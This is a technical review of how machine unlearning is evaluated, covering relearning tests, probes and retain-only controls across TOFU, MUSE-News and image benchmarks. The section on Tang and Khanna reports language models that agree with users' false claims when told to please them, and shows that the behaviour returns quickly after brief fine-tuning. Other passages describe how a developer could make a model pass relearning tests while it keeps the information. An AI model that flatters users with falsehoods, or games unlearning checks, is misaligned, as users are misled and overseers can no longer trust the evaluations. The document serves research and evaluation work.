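One question in TOFU is which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author, most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The correct title is "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle". The retain-only model made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", but its reply repeated the wording of the question, as the true answer does. By a simple count, the reply contains 14 of the true answer's 38 words in the right order, which gives a score of 0.37. This is close to the retain-only model's average on the forget set.

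| Llama 2 model | Forget set | Retain set | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.812 |
| Retain-only | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.818 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.473 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.795 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.834 |

DareU, Lu and colleagues' own method, rewards the model for answers that a classifier can't trace to the deleted data. It comes closest to the retain-only score on the forget set. The model trained to say "I don't know" scores far lower than a model that never saw the authors, so anyone who compares the two can tell that its owner removed something. After gradient ascent, the model no longer answers anything.

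Invented data can also lose its value as a test once a benchmark is online, because later models may be pretrained on it. A retain-only model built from one of them would already contain information about the invented authors. Qwen3 was released in 2025, a year after TOFU, but the retain-only version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.375 on the forget set, about the same as Llama 2, which predates the benchmark. These scores show no sign that Qwen3 had learned the answers.

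### Relearning curves with a reference

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) included a retain-only model in a relearning test on TOFU. Each unlearned model had first forgotten 400 questions, or 10% of the dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 40 of those questions, chosen at random, and tracked its extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only the start of an answer to reproduce the rest exactly. For example, a model that completes a 20-word answer after seeing the first 4 words has supplied 80% of the answer.

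The experiments compared three unlearning methods: gradient difference, negative preference optimisation, and RMU, which disturbs the activations at one layer. Each method was tested with two optimisers: AdamW, a standard optimiser that scales the change to each weight separately, and SOAP, which accounts for how the entries of a weight matrix vary together.

The retain-only model's extraction strength stayed low throughout. Training on the 40 questions therefore didn't reveal the other answers, and a sharp rise in an unlearned model can't come from the fine-tuning data alone. After RMU with AdamW, extraction strength rebounded sharply. Negative preference optimisation ended with the lowest values under both optimisers, and with SOAP it stayed close to the retain-only model throughout. With every method, the SOAP version ended lower than the AdamW version. Choi and colleagues show these results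 only as curves, so it is uncertain how far each unlearned model rose above the retain-only model.

The retain-only reference model is especially important here because many of the shown and hidden questions are about the same authors. The 400 questions cover 20 authors, so a random draw of 40 includes about two per author, and only two or three authors are likely to have none. Some shown answers may help with hidden ones, but any such help was also available to the retain-only model, and its score hardly moved.

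A score that stays close to the reference is weaker evidence, because extraction strength counts only exact wording. A model that had recovered an author's birthplace but phrased the answer differently could still score low.

Choi and colleagues suggest that SOAP makes RMU harder to reverse because it moves the activations for forgotten text further from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar pattern for distances between weights in image classifiers.

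### When fine-tuning repairs a damaged model

The retain-only curve can't show how much of a model's recovery comes from repairing its ability to write, because the retain-only model was never damaged. Suppose a tester fine-tunes the gradient ascent model in Lu and colleagues' table until it writes sentences again, and its score on the forget set rises from 0.000 to 0.38. A model that was never trained on the authors gets the same score by repeating the question and making up a title, so fine-tuning may have restored only the ability to write.

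Less extreme damage causes the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned Llama 2 models on a small subset of the forget set from MUSE-News, for 75 steps with four examples each. The verbatim score compares the model's continuation of a news article with the true text. The question score measures whether answers about the articles contain the right keywords. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, SAM is a version trained to withstand small changes to the weights, and PARS is the researchers' own method.

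| Model | Verbatim, before | Verbatim, after | Questions, before | Questions, after | Retained questions, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 55.2 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 42.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
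| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

After relearning, two of the models reproduced the articles better than the original model had (73.2 and 78.9, compared with 56.3), so fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text. The test did not include a retain-only model, so we can't tell how much of the other increases also came from new learning.

Negative preference optimisation lowered the score on forgotten questions by 22.4 points and the score on retained questions by 13.4, so more than half of the apparent forgetting could be general damage. Relearning restored 8.8 points, which is less than the possible damage, so repair of that damage could explain the whole recovery. The paper does not report a score on retained questions after relearning, which would help to settle this.

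PARS had the lowest score on both measures after relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that these scores were 61% and 19% lower than SAM's, but the figures in their table give 35% and 10%.

General benchmarks may not detect damage to knowledge related to the forgotten material, so Ataee and Triantafillou measure changes on three kinds of text: the forgotten material, harmless material from the same field, and unrelated material from Wikipedia. They use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. After RMU removed WMDP knowledge from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, perplexity was about 10,000 times as high as before on the forgotten material and 100 times as high on the harmless material from the same field, but unchanged on Wikipedia text. A tester who checked only Wikipedia text would think the model was intact,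 and could then mistake the recovery of its general knowledge of the field for the return of forgotten facts.

The tester should therefore follow neighbouring retained questions throughout relearning and compute

(F_after − F_before) − (A_after − A_before)

where F is accuracy on hidden questions from the forget set and A is accuracy on neighbouring questions that the fine-tuning data don't cover. Suppose F rises from 5% to 45%. If A rises from 10% to 50%, the difference is zero and repair is a sufficient explanation. If A rises only from 50% to 52%, 38 points remain to be explained. The subtraction is fair only if the original model found both kinds of question about equally easy, and it can mislead when one score is already near its ceiling.

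Invented data allow a stronger control, in which the reference suffers the same kind of damage:

1. Choose two groups of invented authors, A and B, and a larger group R to retain.
2. Train one model on A and R, and another on B and R.
3. Make the first model unlearn A and the second unlearn B, with the same method and settings.
4. Fine-tune both on some questions about A, and test them on the other questions about A.
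5. Repeat the experiment with the roles of A and B exchanged.

Both models have gone through unlearning, but only the first ever learned about group A. If the two suffered similar damage, an advantage for the first model can't come from general repair. In the definition by Golatkar and colleagues, the second model's unlearning run would be S₀, the procedure applied to the retrained model, because that run doesn't use the forget set.

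### Ten examples can teach a behaviour

Some unlearning aims to remove a behaviour. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, worked with two 32-billion-parameter language models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. QwQ answers Filton when asked neutrally where Concorde was built. But if its instructions say to please the user and the user names another place, it agrees with the user.

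Each item in their forget set contains a question asked both neutrally and under pressure, along with the model's own answers. They keep only questions on which the answer flips. One of their methods, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give its neutral answer even under pressure. A string search then checks three sampled answers and flags any that repeat the user's false claim.

| Test | QwQ | R1 |
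|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After unlearning | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| After 10 steps on deceptive answers it had unlearned | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| After 10 steps on deceptive answers to other questions | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Training on honest answers is a useful control because it shows that ordinary further training doesn't bring the behaviour back. The fast return after ten deceptive examples is harder to interpret because the model may have learned the behaviour anew. Ten examples can't contain hundreds of forgotten facts, but they can teach the rule "agree with the user", and each test question already contains the false claim to repeat.

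Tang and Khanna therefore gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had been honest. QwQ repeated the false claim on 44% of them and R1 on 31%, so models can learn a good part of the behaviour afresh. The unlearned models rose further, to between 65% and 83%, which is consistent with a lasting influence of the old behaviour. However, these results come from a different group of questions. The original models may have stayed honest where they were most confident of the answer, and those answers would be harder to corrupt. A closer comparison would use the unlearned models' results on the same questions.

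The result also depends on which weights the tester trains. Tang and Khanna made their changes with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, and relearning through that adapter took ten steps. They also merged the adapter into QwQ's weights and relearned with a fresh one. After ten steps on the same examples, the rate was 2.2% in one run and 3.3% in another, although it was 88.3% after 25 steps. Merging leaves a model's outputs the same apart from rounding, so a tester who stopped at ten steps would have reached opposite conclusions about two versions of the same model. Relearning was probably delayed because a fresh adapter starts with no effect on the model, so its first steps change little.

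### A decoder that writes answers from hidden states

A language model turns its last hidden state (the activations for the current position) into text by multiplying it by an output matrix, which gives a score for each possible next token. Reisizadeh and colleagues probe an unlearned model by training a new output matrix for an earlier layer:

1. They freeze the model and take the hidden states at layer ℓ for each question and the part of the answer written so far.
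2. They start the new matrix from a copy of the unlearned model's own output matrix.
3. They train it on 80% of the forget questions for up to 50 epochs, and stop early if it no longer improves.
4. They let it write answers to the remaining 20%, one token at a time, and score the text.

The training loss for a question q with answer a is

−Σ_t log P( a_t | W_ℓ R_ℓ(q, a_<t) )

where R_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, W_ℓ is the new matrix, and a_<t is the answer before token t. Reisizadeh and colleagues call this a generative probe and contrast it with linear ones. But each step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so it is also a linear probe, with a label for every token in the vocabulary instead of one for each class.

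On MUSE-News, the decoders recovered significant amounts of the article text from several layers of models that had largely stopped producing it. In the final layers, they also answered questions about the articles better than the models themselves did, for every unlearning method except possibly PARS, which the researchers had trained against such decoders. The researchers show the results for each layer only as curves. The test set contains 20 of the 100 questions, so each question changes accuracy by five percentage points.

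One question is what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. The table gives the year each model wrote and the start of the decoder's output from layer 28.

| Method | Model's answer | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation | 2004 | 2005 |
| SimNPO | 2000 | 2005 |
| SAM | 2001 | 2005 |
| PARS | 2012 | "2 Silicon Valley techies" |

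Three decoders found the right year where the models gave wrong ones. The most obvious explanation is that the article's content was still in the hidden states, but there are two others. One is that the model had learned something relevant in pretraining. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which a model trained on web text has probably learned, so 2005 is a good guess for the year of the stag party. A retain-only model would have learned this too.

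The decoder's training may also explain part of its success. It was trained on 80 questions with short keyword answers, whereas the model's output matrix had just been trained to suppress such answers. The comparison therefore changes both the layer and the training of the matrix. Retraining the output matrix at the last layer on the same questions would separate the two effects. This would amount to held-out relearning with everything but that matrix frozen.

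On TOFU, overlap between questions could also help the decoder, because a random split puts about 16 of each author's 20 questions in its training set.

All these concerns require the same control, a decoder trained on a retain-only model's hidden states with the same split. Reisizadeh and colleagues' original models were fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets, so a retain-only version was feasible, but they don't report one. Their results show that a trained decoder can recover more from these models than the models' own outputs reveal, but not how much of that is residual information.

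### Information about the answer that comes from the question

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a theorem about information that a model holds but doesn't express. Unlike the image classifiers, which have many directions in their features that don't affect the output, Llama 2 computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 features and may have none. They therefore consider a direction v that has almost no effect, in the sense that a step of length 1 along v changes every token's score by the same amount to within ε. The softmax function cancels the shared part. Under their assumptions,

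I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²) and I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

S is the meaning of the right answer, R is the last hidden state, Z is the next token, and C is the prompt together with the answer so far. For a given answer, the position of R along v has mean μ_S and variance τ². N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If μ_S is normal with variance 100, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 2.3 nats of information about the answer and the output carries at most 0.01 nats.

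The two quantities aren't directly comparable, because only the second holds the prompt fixed. Suppose a tester gives a model 20 questions about invented authors, each with a different answer. A model never trained on these authors still has a different hidden state for each question, because the wording differs. Anyone with the answer sheet can use the hidden state to identify the question and look up its answer, so the mutual information is log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits, even though the model's weights contain no information about the answers. A large I(S; R) may therefore only reflect differences between the questions.

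The decoder has to be tested on questions it wasn't trained on, because memorizing the answers to its training questions doesn't help it with unrelated new ones. The tester can measure the remaining risk of memorization with a control task, by giving each author a random birthplace, training the decoder on some wordings of the question and testing it on others.

Differences between texts can also distort the results of a test that tries to tell forgotten examples from new ones. Lu and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on their TOFU models and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training example above a new one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The attack scored 1.000 on the original Llama 2 model, but it also scored 0.997 on the retain-only model, which was never trained on the forgotten examples. They attribute this to differences between the forgotten questions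 and the comparison questions. On a set of paper abstracts, the corresponding scores were 0.911 and 0.580, so the attack did detect training there. A probe for membership in the TOFU forget set could also succeed by detecting differences between the questions, rather than the effects of training, if it used the same comparison questions.

### Probes that tell two prompts apart

To look for traces of the deceptive behaviour in their models, Tang and Khanna recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt at every eighth layer, and trained a linear classifier there to separate prompts with pressure from neutral ones. Its cross-validated accuracy was 0.99 on the original models and between 0.93 and 0.99 after counterfactual distillation.

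This accuracy isn't evidence that the model stores the old behaviour. One prompt contains an instruction to please the user and a wrong guess, and the other doesn't, so any model that processes its prompt should represent the difference, including one that was always honest. A high score is even desirable, because the model needs to detect such instructions to follow the legitimate ones. Tang and Khanna treat the result only as a sign that the model still detects the pressure.

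A second measurement used the direction from the average neutral activation to the average activation under pressure at each layer, and recorded where prompts with pressure lay along it. At layer 8, the directions in the original and unlearned models were similar, with a cosine of 0.88 for QwQ and 0.95 for R1, where 1 means identical. At layer 56, unlearning moved the average position of prompts with pressure from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1.

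Unlearning left the early response to pressure largely in place and reversed the late one. Tang and Khanna suggest that this explains why ten steps of fine-tuning undo the unlearning, since a few updates could cancel a late shift. This is plausible, but they don't test it by removing the shift directly.

A probe for the behaviour itself would have to predict on which questions the original model gives in to the user. They tried this too, but the AUC was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1. A probe this weak before unlearning can't show whether unlearning removed the signal, and they draw no conclusion from its results.

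## Can a model pass both tests and still hold the information?

A model can pass both tests and still hold the information, even if the tests work well on the original model, because unlearning may change the information's form without removing it. Fine-tuning may then fail to recover it within the tester's budget, and a linear probe may fail to find it in the chosen layer. Lemma 1 of Golatkar and colleagues implies that a readout, such as the result of either test, can understate the difference between unlearned and retrained models but never overstate it, so both tests can miss the difference.

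### Slow relearning without deletion

A badly damaged network may learn slowly regardless of how much information it has kept. This likely happened in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, where Tran and Woo used SalUn to make a ResNet-50 unlearn a random 30% of its Tiny-ImageNet training images. The model relearned those images more slowly than models treated with SCRUB or fine-tuned on the retain set. But its accuracy on the retained training images was only 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model, so damage could explain the delay.

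Overall accuracy can miss damage that affects only inputs close to the forget set. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) proposes measuring this damage as the divergence, on those inputs, between the unlearned model's probabilities and the original model's probabilities with the forgotten classes masked out. A large divergence suggests local damage, but a retrained model may also diverge from the original there, so the tester needs to measure that divergence too.

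Poor fine-tuning settings can also hide a difference. *UnAct* (2026), which unlearns a class by intervening on activations instead of following gradients, compares its method with SSD in a relearning test. At each step, the model trains on m forgotten images mixed with retained ones. With m = 1, the accuracy of the retrained model, which serves as the reference, fell on the retained classes to between 4.4% and 40.6% within 50 steps, depending on the dataset. The researchers draw no conclusion from that setting because the test damaged the retrained model.

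In the vision transformer experiment, the learning rate kept the retrained model's accuracy on the retained classes high. After five steps with m = 5, accuracy on the forgotten class was 87.3% for UnAct, 33.6% for SSD and 0.0% for the retrained model. In another experiment, on CIFAR-20, UnAct's model recovered more slowly than SSD's with m = 5 but faster with m = 25, so a single setting would have given an unreliable ranking.

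### Undoing a suppression

Relearning can also be slow because the model first has to reverse what unlearning taught it. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. The grammar's rules build each sequence of 16 tokens as a tree with four levels, with six equivalent ways to expand every symbol in the main experiment. The researchers pretrained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. This resembles unlearning by fine-tuning on the retain set.

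The networks soon produced the deleted rules only rarely, but they could still interpret them in context for far longer. To test relearning, the researchers retrained a network on the full grammar from various points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until 45% of the expansions at each level used a deleted rule, close to the normal 50%. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized network on the same grammar.

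After the early suppression, the fine-tuned network relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 faster than the new network learned them, with a larger advantage at higher levels. At level 1, which governs pairs of neighbouring tokens, the fine-tuned network was slower from every starting point. It has to undo the suppression of these simple rules first, while a new network learns them within very few steps. The relearning results come from a single seed.

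At level 1, a linear probe detected an intact representation that a test of relearning speed would have missed. The researchers trained the probe to identify a symbol in sequences that used only the kept rules, then tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule expanded that symbol into lower-level ones. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% long after the network had stopped producing the deleted rules.

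However, a randomly initialized network is a weak baseline. A network trained from scratch on only the kept rules would also learn to give the deleted rules low probability, so it might be just as slow at level 1. It would also know half the grammar, which could help it at the higher levels. Comparing the fine-tuned network with itself over the course of training gives stronger evidence. Its relearn time began to rise while probe accuracy was still close to 100%, as further training made the deleted rules less probable. A developer could therefore lengthen the relearn time by continuing to suppress the deleted rules, without removing their representation.

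The learning rate used for unlearning affects how long this situation lasts. Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that keeps the size of each weight's step close to the learning rate η. A steady gradient moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, but random fluctuations move it by only about η√t. To move a weight by a distance d therefore takes about

d/η steps with a steady gradient, and d²/η² steps with random fluctuations

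Suppression followed the first pattern, and the loss of representations followed the second. When the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003, suppression should have taken about 3 times as many steps and the loss of representations about 11 times as many. The measured curves matched this scaling. Unlearning at a low learning rate can therefore change a model's answers while leaving its representations intact for much longer. In another experiment, a penalty that pulled the weights towards their original values did not affect suppression, but a strong enough penalty kept probe accuracy close to 100% for the whole run.

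Luo and colleagues also trained a 34-million-parameter model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone, this time including a reference model trained only on English. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model had largely stopped writing French but recovered it almost immediately when trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it took almost as long to relearn French as the English-only model took to learn it. By then, it was also harder to tell coherent French sentences from shuffled ones using the model's activations. Long training on the retain set can therefore remove most of the relearning advantage, although the fine-tuning used only one seed.

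### Information that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can fail because the label depends on a combination of features. Suppose two features each take the value 1 or −1, with equal numbers of images at each of the four combinations, and an image belongs to the forgotten class when the features have the same sign. No straight line puts more than three of the four groups on the correct side, and logistic regression gives both features zero weight, so it does no better than guessing. The product of the two features, however, identifies every image correctly. A small nonlinear probe could find this, but it can also learn more from its own training labels, so comparisons with the retrained model and a control task become even more important.

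The information may also be in another layer. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed half of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. One of their methods keeps the early layers and retrains the last two blocks and the final layer from scratch. The resulting model misclassified 1.1% of the forgotten images, compared with 9.5% for the fully retrained model, although its accuracy on test images was slightly lower. The new layers had not trained on the forgotten images, so the advantage must have come from the early layers. A linear probe on those layers might still miss the information, because the later blocks transform the features nonlinearly before the final layer uses them.

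In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues fitted a probe at the input and after every layer and reported the best result, which reduces the risk of choosing the wrong layer. But the probe's training data contained no deleted rules. When the probe's accuracy finally fell, the network might have moved those rules to a new direction instead of losing them. Training a probe on sequences with the deleted rules could have tested this. The network's predictions after contexts with deleted rules became worse at about the same time, so it could no longer use those rules well.

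Too few labels can hide even a clear linear difference. In an invented case, a layer has 512 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the means of the forgotten class and the other images are a distance δ = 3 apart. If the tester estimates the means from n images per group and applies the nearest-class-centre rule, its accuracy is approximately

Pr( Z ≤ ½δ² / √(δ² + 2·512/n) )

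where Z follows the standard normal distribution. This gives 62% with 5 images per group, 80% with 50, and 91% with 500, while a tester who knew the true means would get 93%. If the two means coincide in the retrained model, its accuracy is 50% whatever the number of labels. With five images, the tester would see an excess of only 12 points, which could easily look like chance.

### Recognising slightly altered images

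Both tests usually work with the forgotten images as they are. Hsu and colleagues instead add small random changes and compare how often the unlearned and retrained models still give the right label. They call an advantage for the unlearned model "residual knowledge", in a different sense from that of Goel and colleagues. For a forgotten image x with label y, the measure is

r_τ(x, y) = Pr[ m(x′) = y ] / Pr[ a(x′) = y ]

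where m is the unlearned model, a is the retrained model, and x′ is a random image within distance τ of x. The researchers estimate both probabilities from 100 altered copies and average the ratio over the forget set. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the altered images more often. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a distance of about 0.03.

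The table compares this measure with relearn time, which is the number of epochs until the loss on the forget set is within 5% of the original model's. The small dataset has 200 training images for each of five CIFAR-10 classes. NTK unlearning approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, and RURK is the researchers' own method. Error rates and relearn times are averages over three trials.

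| Dataset | Model | Error on forgotten images | Relearn time | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Retrained | 8.33% | 3.33 | 1 by definition |
| Small | NTK | 7.00% | 4.67 | Above 1 |
| Small | RURK | 5.67% | 2.00 | Near 1, lower for larger changes |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 9.47% | 17.33 | 1 by definition |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient ascent | 61.37% | 1.00 | Below 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SSD | 66.45% | 7.33 | Below 1 |
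| CIFAR-10 | RURK | 14.63% | Over 30 | Near 1, lower for larger changes |

The NTK model would pass a relearning test, because it relearned the forgotten images more slowly than the retrained model and had a similar error rate before relearning. But it recognised altered copies of those images more often than the retrained model did. The gradient ascent model recognised the images less often than the retrained model but relearned them in one epoch.

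A residual knowledge ratio above 1 isn't proof of retention either, because the unlearned model may tolerate noise better than the retrained one on all images. The tester can check this by computing the ratio on images of the same class that neither model trained on.

Averaging the ratios also tends to push the score above 1. If the unlearned model recognises altered copies of one image 90% of the time and the retrained model 30%, the ratio is 3. If the figures are reversed for a second image, its ratio is 0.33, and the average is 1.67 even though neither model has an advantage overall. Two models retrained with different seeds could therefore score above 1 against each other. The retrained model scores 1 in the table only because it is compared with itself, so a second retrained model would be a better control.

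Hsu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, unlearned and retrained models are likely to disagree either on an image or on some slightly altered version of it. The proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, almost every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. It also makes the strong assumption that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. The result covers any kind of disagreement, and two retrained models can disagree without either containing anything about the forget set.

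### When the test becomes the training target

RURK trains the model to do well on the measure of residual knowledge by lowering the loss on the retain set and raising it on altered versions of forgotten images that the model still recognises. Since an owner normally has no retrained model during unlearning, the method can only push the measure down and can't stop at the reference value of 1. On the small dataset, RURK suppressed recognition of the altered images, but the model still relearned the forget set in 2 epochs, faster than the retrained model.

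Tran and Woo instead train against relearning speed. Their relearning convergence delay adds up the error on the forget set during relearning:

RCD = Σ_{t=0}^{K} (e_t − e*)

Here e_t is the error after t steps or epochs, e* is the error of a model fully trained on the forget set, and K is the length of the test. The result is the area between the relearning curve and its final level. It needs no threshold and is defined even for a model that never recovers. In the classification experiments, the delay is the error rate summed over 100 epochs. In one experiment, it was 44.91 for the retrained model, 30.82 for random labels, 8.37 for SCRUB, and 4.32 for fine-tuning on the retain set.

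Step size affects the relearning delay measured over a fixed number of epochs, because it limits how far the model's weights can move in that time. Tran and Woo tried step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. In class unlearning, the methods were almost indistinguishable at the smallest step size.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove under further assumptions that, with the loss in place of the error rate,

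RCD ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) (L₀ − L*)

where L₀ is the starting loss on the forget set, L* is its minimum, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures at the start. With a step size of 1/λ_max, each step removes at least a fraction λ_min/λ_max of the remaining excess loss, and adding up what is left gives the bound. They therefore aim to increase both the starting loss and the ratio of curvatures. However, raising an upper bound need not raise the delay itself.

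A model can become slower to relearn without losing any information. Suppose a developer divides a feature by 10 and multiplies the weight that reads it by 10. The model's outputs stay the same, but the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight is a hundred times lower. If a tester then trains only that weight, relearning takes about a hundred times as many steps at the same small learning rate. A probe that rescales features before fitting would find as much information as before.

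Tran and Woo's method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning, updates the weights θ by

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)ξ − η∇L_r + cη∇L_f

L_r and L_f are the losses on the retain and forget sets, c sets the strength of gradient ascent, and ξ is a fresh set of random starting weights. Mixing in ξ is meant to return the network gradually to an untrained state, with α = 0.9999 on CIFAR-10. But independent random draws mostly cancel out, so without the gradient terms, the weights would settle at a standard deviation √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times that of a new network, or about 0.7% of it. At this setting, the mixing acts mainly as weight decay. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that weight decay reduces recovery of hidden images but doesn't stop it.

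The method did well in Tran and Woo's classification tests. With 30% of Tiny-ImageNet removed at random, the version with mixing alone differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.4 points across accuracy and membership inference, compared with 5.0 for fine-tuning on the retain set. Its relearning delay was also high. These results are consistent with removal, but they could also reflect resistance to fine-tuning, because Tran and Woo fine-tuned the model on the forget set itself and measured the error on the same images. Held-out relearning or a probe on the frozen network would help distinguish the two.

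An experiment with image generators gives more reason for doubt. Tran and Woo removed nudity from Stable Diffusion with SalUn and with ESD, a method that trains the generator to ignore the unwanted concept, then fine-tuned the models with Adam to restore it. Adding Tran and Woo's two components lowered the delay from 538.0 to 517.2 for ESD and from 530.4 to 506.5 for SalUn, so the models with the components relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their approach is less effective against Adam. This may be because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, which can offset unfavourable curvature. But the task changed along with the optimiser, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

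### Slower than never having learned

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better. This agrees with the retrained standard only while the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained one. A model retrained without the forget set retains none of that set's influence, so further deletion can't explain a delay beyond the retrained model's range. The extra delay must come from something else, such as damage, suppression or an unfavourable starting point. Likely examples are Amnesiac's failure to recover a class that most retrained models learned and the slow relearning of MNIST digits by the unlearned generators in *UNO*.

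Unusually slow relearning can also reveal what the owner removed. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on several unfamiliar classes and most take about 20 epochs but one takes 60, that one is probably the deleted class. For data deletion, the relearning time should therefore fall within the range of several retrained models.

Probe accuracy should also be compared with the retrained model's in both directions, since it can be too low as well as too high. In one case, Gao and colleagues' class-mean classifier pushed it far below the retrained model's, which may suit the removal of a concept but doesn't match retraining. An owner who wants to stop others from restoring a dangerous capability may likewise prefer slow relearning to a match with retraining. The owner is then claiming that the model resists relearning, and should test that claim against several optimisers, learning rates and kinds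 of fine-tuning data.

### Four combinations of results

The table applies when the tester has compared the unlearned model with several retrained ones under identical settings. "Not faster" includes relearning more slowly than the retrained models, and "not above" includes scoring below them on the probe. Either result also means that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one.

| Relearning | Probe | Explanations still open | Next experiment |
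|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Above | The features still hold information from the forget set, or unlearning itself made the forgotten class easier to separate | Apply the same unlearning procedure, without the forget set, to a retrained model and repeat both tests |
| Faster | Not above | The information is in another layer or a nonlinear form, the probe had too few labels, the starting weights favour relearning, or the model gives the forgotten label to everything | Check accuracy on the retained classes during relearning, then fit linear and small nonlinear probes at every layer with increasing numbers of labels |
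| Not faster | Above | Suppression, damage or poor settings slow relearning, or the probe reads a separation that unlearning created | Repeat relearning with several optimisers and learning rates, and compare it with a matched class that the same model never learned |
| Not faster | Not above | The information is gone, both tests missed it, or damage hides it | Confirm that the original model shows an excess on both tests, then try held-out relearning on unusual examples and recognition of altered images |
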